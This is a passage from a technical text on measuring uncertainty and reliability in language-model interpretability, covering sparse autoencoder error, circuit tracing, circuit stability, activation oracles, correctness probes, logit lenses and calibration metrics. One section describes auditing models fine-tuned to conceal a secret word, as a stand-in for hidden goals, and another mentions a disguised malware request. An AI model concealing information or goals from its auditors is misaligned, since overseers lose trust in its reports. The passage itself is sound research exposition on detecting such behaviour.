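The two measures can rank SAEs differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace the hidden states of several layers at once.

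FVU has a further weakness when the variance is very uneven. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, where a single direction held 70 to 99.9% of the variance. The cause is the outlier dimensions described in the previous section. If that direction has a share *w* of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

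If *w* is 0.99, an SAE that perfectly reproduces only the main direction would explain 99% of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% unexplained outside the main direction. The unexplained share was about 890 times larger outside the main direction than overall.

Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the remaining directions by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% for the other models they tested, but much of the variance in those directions remained unexplained. Engineers who report an SAE's FVU should therefore also report it with the main direction excluded.

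### What the residual contains

Engels and colleagues tested whether the residual is random noise, which could be ignored without losing anything, by trying to predict it. They ran published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted a linear map from the hidden state to the residual on 150,000 states, and checked the map on about 97,000 others. The headline results were that the map explained about half of the variance in the residual, and a similar regression explained over 90% of the variance in the residual's squared length. Results for individual SAEs ranged from 15 to 72% for the residual and from 70 to 95% for its squared length.

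A residual is linearly predictable when the SAE misses whole directions. In the small example, whenever the SAE keeps only the first feature, the residual is the second coordinate of the hidden state, which a linear map can copy. A larger dictionary could learn such directions. The unpredictable part looks harder to remove, because its size in the middle layers stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew when the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part, the SAE for the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions and found features that were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

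Later work suggests that the proportions depend on the SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller residual, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the predictable part consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use "dark matter" for several measurements that are not interchangeable, and they consider it unresolved why some error seems to remain however large the dictionary is.

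The part an SAE leaves unexplained at one layer may also be easier to interpret at another. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes tests on a part of Gemma 2 2B that matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the SAE errors from the residual stream destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE features in later layers brought it back. The missing information had therefore reached features that the later SAEs could represent. The researchers call these results preliminary.

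### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, keeps the residuals in its account of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each transcoder feature reads the hidden state at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

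Errors of this size build up over the layers. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, its top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the residuals back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for that prompt, because the residuals would be different for any other.

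The result is a diagram called an attribution graph, which links the input tokens to the output logits through the active features. Each residual appears as an error node, which has arrows leading out but none leading in, because nothing in the graph explains where its value came from.

Two scores, completeness and replacement, measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the logit. It defines replacement as the share of the paths from the tokens to the logits that run only through features.

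Suppose a logit gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its own input from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.81$$

The replacement score is lower than completeness because it multiplies the shares along each path, and an error node can enter at every additional step. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph built with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Replacement probably dropped so much because the paths were longer. On a different prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate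 transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

The method can do well on average and still fail on some prompts. In the graph for one disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The researchers also remove minor nodes from the graphs that people read, which makes those graphs less complete. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the default of 55.

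The scores also miss some errors entirely. Because the method freezes attention, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it had picked that option. Mistaken labels don't lower the scores either. Even for simple addition, the researchers at first labeled a feature as "sums ending in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

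A direct test is to change a feature in both the adjusted model and the original, then compare the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph can therefore account for a model's exact output and still predict the effects of an intervention poorly.

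### How much circuits change

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that supposedly carries out one of the model's behaviours. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here *m* is a measure of performance, such as a logit margin, and "nothing" is the model with every component set to its average activation. The score becomes erratic when the full model performs hardly better than this baseline, because the denominator is close to zero. In the verb tests on Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. The average fell to 0.53 after the researchers excluded prompts on which the full model had low confidence. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

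In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked whether repeating a circuit search would produce the same circuit. They tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard language tasks. For every prompt, the search scores each connection, or edge, by how much the output changes when the edge carries the value it would have had for an altered prompt. It then averages the scores over all prompts and keeps the most important edges.

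The exact scores for GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Calculating exact scores takes too long for most models, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients. Estimates from a common gradient method often had a standard deviation larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search with different prompts. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer than the full model.

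| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. The paraphrase row leaves out the subject-verb agreement task, on which circuits for one Llama model had errors of about 75%. This omission may partly explain the row's low average error.

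Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is surprising because two new sets of prompts should differ about as much as two resamples of the same size. The new sets may have been larger or more uniform. An engineer who can generate more prompts should check the resampling results against new sets.

Changing the search method had a larger effect. On a task about comparing years, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their circuit errors were 19% and 20%. On a task about identifying people in a sentence, two other methods gave circuits that shared a single edge, but both had an error of 69%, so neither explained much.

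### A bootstrap interval for each edge

Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a result would vary with other data by drawing new samples from the data at hand. An engineer can use it to put a margin of error on every edge of a circuit:

1. Fix the search method, the way of altering prompts and the rule for keeping edges before looking at any results.
2. Calculate and store every edge's score for each of the *n* prompts. Keep each prompt together with its altered version. If many prompts share a template, treat all the prompts from one template as a unit.
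3. Draw *n* prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Average the stored scores over this sample and apply the rule for keeping edges.
4. Repeat the third step at least 100 times, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, or about 1,000 times for more precise intervals.
5. For each edge, report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its average scores, and the share of samples in which the rule kept it.
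6. Report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this is above 0.8.

The share in the fifth step matters because a circuit can change a lot between samples even when every edge's score is precise and changes little. Suppose an edge's scores over 100 prompts have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The mean then has a standard error of 0.02, so its interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.24, well above zero. But if the rule keeps only edges that score above 0.19, this edge appears in only about 69% of the samples.

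These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. To show how the method affects the results, the engineer has to repeat the whole procedure with other reasonable settings and report those results separately.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states in ordinary sentences. It gives no margin of error with its answers, and it often answers even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether any measure of confidence can separate an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones.

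The test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The software recorded the model's hidden states at the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me". It scaled these vectors and added them to the oracle's own hidden states, so the oracle received their directions but not their original lengths. The oracle then had to name the word. With 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking, this gave 6,000 answers for each method and oracle. Without the hidden states, an oracle could be right at most one time in 20.

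The researchers tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 56–78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 7–43 | 0.64–0.81 |
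| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 4–26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 8–13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless for predicting whether their answers were correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. But the oracles' output probabilities were informative, and even the probabilities of the five confidence labels predicted correctness to some degree. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that chat models learn to write high numbers in training.

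Scoring the 20 candidate words directly worked best and also made the oracles more accurate. In free text, a generic word such as "secret" or "password" can take probability away from the right answer, and a fixed list excludes such words. But this method only works if the list contains the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list.

Agreement among sampled answers can be measured without a list. It was reasonably well calibrated on some oracles without any adjustment, and for the others, five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling. These results come from a single task, and all four oracles share the same training recipe. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. The largest Qwen oracle was 6% accurate with hidden states from halfway through the model and 41% accurate with states from three quarters through.

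### When several explanations fit

A deeper objection is that an explanation can be faithful and stable without being the only one that fits. Suppose a hidden state is (1.6, 0). An SAE can represent it with one feature in the direction (1, 0) at strength 1.6, or with two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so we can't use the residual to choose between them, and more data of the same kind would not help.

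Delisle and Tan found this in practice when they trained SAEs several times from different random starting weights and ranked the features by how much removing each one raised the loss. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many of the top features were pieces of the dominant direction, like the pair in the example. Removing one of that pair leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the −0.6 is an error that the removed feature had been cancelling. A feature can therefore look important because of how the SAE divided up the state, regardless of its role in the model.

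Stability can also come from the method instead of the model. When the researchers penalised the total strength of the features, the share of top features that recurred in GPT-2 rose from 6% to 95%, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. The penalty favours the single feature over the pair because its strength is 1.6, while the pair's total is 2. Runs with the penalty agree because it biases them all towards small totals, and nothing in the hidden states shows that the model has the same bias.

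One reply is to add more tests. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, finds several circuits with perfect scores on two tests, which check whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour and whether the behaviour needs it. Only one circuit ranks first on two further tests, for completeness and independence. But extra tests may not always single out one circuit, and people can disagree about which tests to use.

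A better reply is to claim only what the competing explanations share. Delisle and Tan cite evidence that separately trained SAEs largely span the same subspaces even when their individual features differ. In the example, both versions give the state as (1.6, 0), so an engineer can safely make claims about that direction but not about the number of features. Similarly, an engineer can report the edges that appear in every faithful circuit.

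Many practical claims don't require a circuit to be unique. "Removing this edge changes the answer" is true or false whatever other circuits exist, and an engineer can check it on new prompts. If two explanations predict different results for an intervention, the engineer can run it to see which is right. The objection remains strong against the claim that a particular circuit is *the* mechanism, because that claim also requires ruling out the alternatives.

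## Predicting wrong answers from internal states

Engineers can use a model's hidden states to predict its mistakes without knowing what those states represent. They record the hidden states on many questions, check which answers were right, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the states whether an answer is right. Unlike a distance from normal activations, the probe's score can be tested directly by checking the answers it rates.

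### How to build a probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each node in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

For example, take the two internal nodes of the small network, with activations of 2.3 and 0. If the probe's weights are 0.8 and −0.5 and *b* is −1, the sum is 0.84 and the probability is 0.70. Building a real probe takes six steps:

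1. Run the model on several thousand questions with known answers, and save the hidden states along with the model's answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong. Automatic matching rejects some correct paraphrases, so check a sample by hand.
3. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets, keeping all versions of a question in the same set.
4. Use the validation set to choose a layer and a token. A probe on the last token of the prompt can give a warning before the model writes anything, while one on the last token of the answer has more to go on.
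5. Train the probe, then measure its AUROC on the test set and on a different dataset. Compare it with scores that ignore the hidden states, such as the length of the answer.
6. Calibrate the probabilities on new answers, with the same share of right answers as in real use.

The last step matters because researchers often train probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If such a probe gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being right, the odds are 4 to 1. But if the model is right only 20% of the time in real use, those odds must be divided by four, which lowers the probability to 0.5.

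The probability applies to the answer, not to any node, so the 0.70 in the example isn't a margin of error for the activation of 2.3. A node's weight in the probe doesn't measure that node's reliability either. If two nodes always have the same value, the probe can give them weights of 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, without changing any answer's score.

### From one hidden state to all of them

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe called SAPLMA to detect false statements from a language model's hidden state. Semantic entropy probes, which followed in 2024, use a single run to estimate semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies among several sampled answers to one question. Training these probes doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But if a model makes the same mistake in every sample, its semantic entropy is low, and the probe learns to give the mistake a low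 uncertainty score.

In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) argue that a single hidden state omits most of what the model computed. Their method, ActMap, records the hidden state of every layer at every token of the answer. It averages neighbouring nodes until each state has 128 numbers, then uses 12 statistics, such as the last value and the slope, to summarise how each number changes over the answer. Finally, it averages neighbouring layers until 32 remain. This gives 49,152 numbers for an answer of any length, and a classifier with 2.4 million weights turns them into a probability.

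The ActMap tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models. Token entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

| Task | ActMap | Token entropy | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.875 | 0.826 | 0.762 |
| Questions from web searches | 0.868 | 0.802 | 0.762 |
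| School maths, without written reasoning | 0.835 | 0.777 | 0.674 |
| Whether a news summary is factual | 0.721 | 0.559 | 0.496 |

ActMap's average over all four tasks was 0.825. ACT-ViT, an earlier method that stores 67 times as many numbers, averaged 0.823.

On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, most of ActMap's complexity was unnecessary. A logistic regression on the same numbers scored 0.877, compared with 0.886 for the full method, and using only the last token of the answer scored 0.879. The final layer's state, averaged over tokens, scored 0.754. Dardini and Calegari conclude that the useful information lies in the pattern across layers. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the other layers, because it also replaces the last token with an average over tokens.

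A method with an AUROC of 0.887 may still accept few answers when the error limit is strict. With at most 5% of accepted trivia answers allowed to be wrong, ActMap could accept 18.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and token entropy 6.2%. For summaries, no method accepted a useful share at that error rate. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated when correct answers were rare. The models answered only 17 to 23% of the web-search questions correctly, and restoring this share in the test data raised the expected calibration error to between 15 and 24 percentage points.

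### Middle layers and the logit lens

The last layer isn't always the best one for predicting wrong answers. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their classifier uses the hidden states, the answer's text and its token probabilities. They also tested a simpler probe that uses only hidden states.

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 32 (last) |
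|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONY | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.810 |
| Hidden states only | 0.768 | 0.787 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.759 |

Both did best in the middle of the network, perhaps because the last layers are more specialised in choosing the next token. But for another model, InstructBLIP, HARMONY did best at the last layer, so an engineer has to repeat the comparison for each model.

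The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what the model would output if it stopped at a middle layer. It applies the final normalisation and the output weights to that layer's hidden state. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, write the calculation for a state *x* at layer ℓ as

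$$z_\ell = D\,\frac{x_\ell}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_\ell)}, \qquad \hat{c}_\ell = \arg\max_v\,(w_v \cdot z_\ell)$$

RMS is the square root of the average squared entry, *D* holds the fixed weights of the final normalisation, and *w*ᵥ holds the output weights of token *v*. The result, *ĉ*, is the provisional token.

Suppose the logit of A is the first coordinate of the normalised state and the logit of B is the second. If a middle layer has the state (3, 4), the lens gives logits of 0.85 and 1.13, so the provisional answer is B. If later layers change the state to (8, 4), the logits are 1.26 and 0.63, and the final answer is A.

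Liu and colleagues used the lens to measure how closely each layer's state aligns with the output weights of its provisional token. On school maths problems with a one-billion-weight Llama model, the alignment tended to be higher for correct answers. The difference was clearest at the last layer but was already visible two layers earlier.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the last one, which may not be true. The tuned lens, from 2023, learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses the average sensitivity of the final hidden state to the state at layer ℓ:

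$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying a middle state by this matrix translates it into the directions of the last layer. Using the matrix in reverse gives the direction at layer ℓ that makes the model more likely to write a given word.

### Scores that need no correctness labels

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens to look for doubt inside a model. They collect words that express doubt or certainty and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they subtract the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. They then adjust the four directions to be perpendicular and call the space they span the U-Space.

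The score for an answer has two parts. The first, *A*, measures how far the hidden state points towards doubt at the marker where the model's written reasoning ends. The second, *H̄*, is the average token entropy over the reasoning. The uncertainty score is their product:

$$S = A \times \bar{H}$$

The researchers tested the score on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, three reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion weights, using four sets of questions on maths, science and general knowledge. Its average AUROC was 0.711. The best competitor, which needs five extra passes through the model, scored 0.696. These figures are lower than ActMap's, but the models and most of the tasks were different, and ActMap learned from thousands of labelled answers for each task.

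The U-Space can also show which kind of doubt is strongest at each token. Asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, Qwen3.5 answered that Shakespeare never specifies this, and its internal states at those tokens pointed mostly towards missing information. Because the answer was itself about missing information, the example doesn't show whether the method detected the model's own uncertainty or the subject of the sentence.

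The causal robustness margin measures how much an engineer has to alter a hidden state to change the answer. In the small network, the logit margin is 1.38 and the first node's sensitivity is 0.6. For B's logit to equal A's, the node's value would have to fall by 1.38/0.6 = 2.3, which would take it to zero.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, apply this idea to language models. They use the Jacobian lens to find the word that most often comes out on top in the last ten layers, just before the answer begins. They then add that word's direction *v* to the hidden state in all ten layers:

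$$h_\ell \to h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}\,v_\ell$$

They increase the size of α from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, trying positive and negative values, until the meaning of the answer changes. The margin is the size of α at that point. Finding it can take up to 100 extra runs, since there are 50 sizes and two signs. The margin applies only to this direction, and a smaller push in another direction might also change the answer.

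Across three models (7 to 12 billion weights) and five sets of questions, wrong answers had smaller average margins than right ones in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, the average was 0.047 for wrong answers and 0.151 for right ones. The margin's AUROC for predicting wrong answers ranged from 0.558 to 0.751. On trivia, token entropy predicted wrong answers better than the margin for all three models and needed only one run. For Llama, its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.743 for the margin.

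The margin improved some other scores when combined with them. For Gemma-3-12B on trivia, combining it with the agreement among ten sampled answers raised the AUROC from 0.653 to 0.752. But on medical exam questions, combining it with token entropy lowered the AUROC for all three models.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama's wrong answers had an average margin of 0.137, more than twice the 0.058 average for its right answers on the medical exam. A threshold chosen for one subject could therefore fail on another.

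The researchers also fine-tuned the models on facts about selected people and things. For Llama, the average margin of answers that went from wrong to right rose from 0.040 to 0.072, as expected if learning makes an answer more stable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the margin over all questions about the selected subjects rose by 0.018, but it also rose by 0.016 for subjects left out of the training, so some of the increase must have another cause.

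### Correctness, difficulty or length

A probe can get a high AUROC by detecting difficult questions. That is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contains information about the particular answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a test combines easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on this test just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure questions about older facts, which the model often gets wrong. It also trains a baseline on the year, subject, length and keywords of each question, and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats this baseline. According to the paper, most studies of probes leave out such a control.

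*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests the difficulty explanation on models that run the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to a baseline that used features of the question raised the AUROC by only about 0.05. A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the difficulty is identical. In 73 such pairs, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. But in another set of 237 pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one 78% of the time, and the probe's signal followed this difference in timing.

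Reasoning models tend to write more when they get an answer wrong, which makes length a particular problem for them. Braun and colleagues controlled for length by sorting answers into ten groups of similar length and averaging the AUROCs from each group.

| Uncertainty score | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Space | 0.711 | 0.692 |
| Token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
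| TokUR, five extra passes | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps, trained on labelled data | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |

The number of tokens in an answer predicted errors nearly as well as U-Space's best competitor, until the researchers compared answers of similar length. U-Space kept most of its advantage in this comparison. Its internal part scored 0.669 on its own, so combining it with token entropy worked better than using either alone.

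In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs of a pooled test. Length explains less when answers are short. On trivia with Qwen3-8B, a predictor that used only answer length scored 0.597, far below ActMap.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

Probes transfer best between similar sets of questions on the same model. Dardini and Calegari trained ActMap in one setting and tested it in another without new labels.

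| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Web-search questions | 0.837 |
| Trivia and web-search questions | School maths | 0.617 |
| Trivia and web-search questions | Summaries | 0.512 |
| Summaries | Trivia and web-search questions | 0.537 |
| Two of the three models | The third model | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 0.520 |

Other studies mostly fit this pattern. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on one of four question sets and tested it on the others, always using layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Most scores were between 0.72 and 0.88. By contrast, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors based on neurons associated with false answers in one subject did not carry over to other subjects.

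A probe can even learn a rule that gives reversed results on other kinds of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the study's main types of true and false statements, which means it usually ranked true and false the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each, which suggests that narrow training data caused the failure, rather than the lack of a common signal.

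A probe's failure on a different model is less surprising, since separately trained networks can use different directions for the same feature. *CHORD* (2026) found that semantic entropy probes and SAPLMA dropped to nearly random scores when moved between three 8-billion-weight models, even though the models' hidden states were the same size.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same separate observer model to read every finished text. A probe uses the observer's hidden states to judge whether the source documents support the text. One probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on responses from six models. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data changed the AUROC on that model by between −0.012 and +0.027. The average across types of task was lower, at 0.859, because some tasks had far more errors than others and the probe could raise its overall score by recognising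 the task. This method can check text from a closed model, but it doesn't measure that model's internal state.

### Whether the signal affects behaviour

A probe can predict a model's mistakes from information the model never uses. Researchers test whether a signal affects behaviour by changing the signal and observing what the model does.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured how confident four models were on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to decline. The models were more likely to decline questions on which they had been less confident, even after the researchers accounted for difficulty.

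For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also subtracted the average hidden state of 25 low-confidence answers from that of 25 high-confidence ones. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden state made the model decline to answer less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This shows that the direction affects behaviour. However, the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, so the direction may partly represent the choice to decline, which would make the result less surprising.

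Braun and colleagues found that pushing a model along the U-Space directions could make it hesitate even on simple questions. Liu and colleagues pushed hidden states towards closer alignment with the provisional token, which slightly raised accuracy. On school maths, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.2% for the Llama model and from 79.9% to 81.0% for Qwen-2.5-3B. They chose the strength of the push separately for each dataset. These experiments show that the directions can change what a model writes, but they don't measure how much the directions contribute to its ordinary mistakes.

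A signal can affect a model's confidence and still be a poor predictor of it. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured how sharply the path of the hidden state bends from one token to the next. In two older models, pushing the hidden state slightly along this path changed the entropy of the next-token prediction, while pushing it in unrelated directions had no effect. The correlation between bending and entropy peaked at about 0.15, so bending explained at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

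Some individual neurons also regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 7B. These neurons have large output weights but write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Instead, they lengthen the hidden state vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits.

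Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1, 0). The model scales it to length 1, then multiplies the first and second coordinates by five to get the logits of A and B. The logit margin is 3.16, and A has a probability of 96%. If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the third coordinate before scaling, the margin falls to 1.96 and the probability to 88%, but A still wins. A calculation that holds the normalisation fixed would find no effect.

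Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in GPT-2 small by setting neurons to their average activation. Also holding the normalisation fixed removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. When these neurons push the prediction towards common tokens, the prediction depends less on the context.

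An active entropy neuron is not a sign that the answer is wrong. In repeated text, for instance, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it stops. Neurons that lower confidence improved the model's predictions when its top token was wrong and worsened them when it was right.

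## Checking whether stated confidence is calibrated

A probe requires access to hidden states, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is and count how often it turns out to be right. Let *C* be the stated confidence in an answer, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Among answers given at 80%, for example, 80% should be right. The same definition applies to probabilities from a probe or from the softmax.

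### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

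The result is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The Brier score compares each stated probability with its own outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum over 100 answers is 22.2, so the Brier score, which is the mean, is 0.222.

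Now suppose the model gives the same answers but gives 69% as its confidence in each one. Since 69 of the 100 answers are right, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.214. Both scores improve, but the stated confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC falls from 0.58 to 0.5.

Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows what happened. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

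$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{acc})^2 \;+\; \mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})$$

where acc without a subscript is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures how far accuracy differs between bins. For the original model, the parts are 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. Its two confidence levels did carry information, but its overconfidence cost more than the information was worth. Relabelling every 90% as 75% would keep the information and lower the score to 0.209. (The next section covers such corrections.)

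These figures are also estimates. The accuracy of 75% in the first group has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{60}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 64% to 86%. The model is therefore almost certainly overconfident in this group, but by anything from 4 to 26 points. In the other group, confidence and accuracy match exactly, but the standard error is 7.7 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 50% or 70%.

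### Why ECE is not enough

If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected Brier score is

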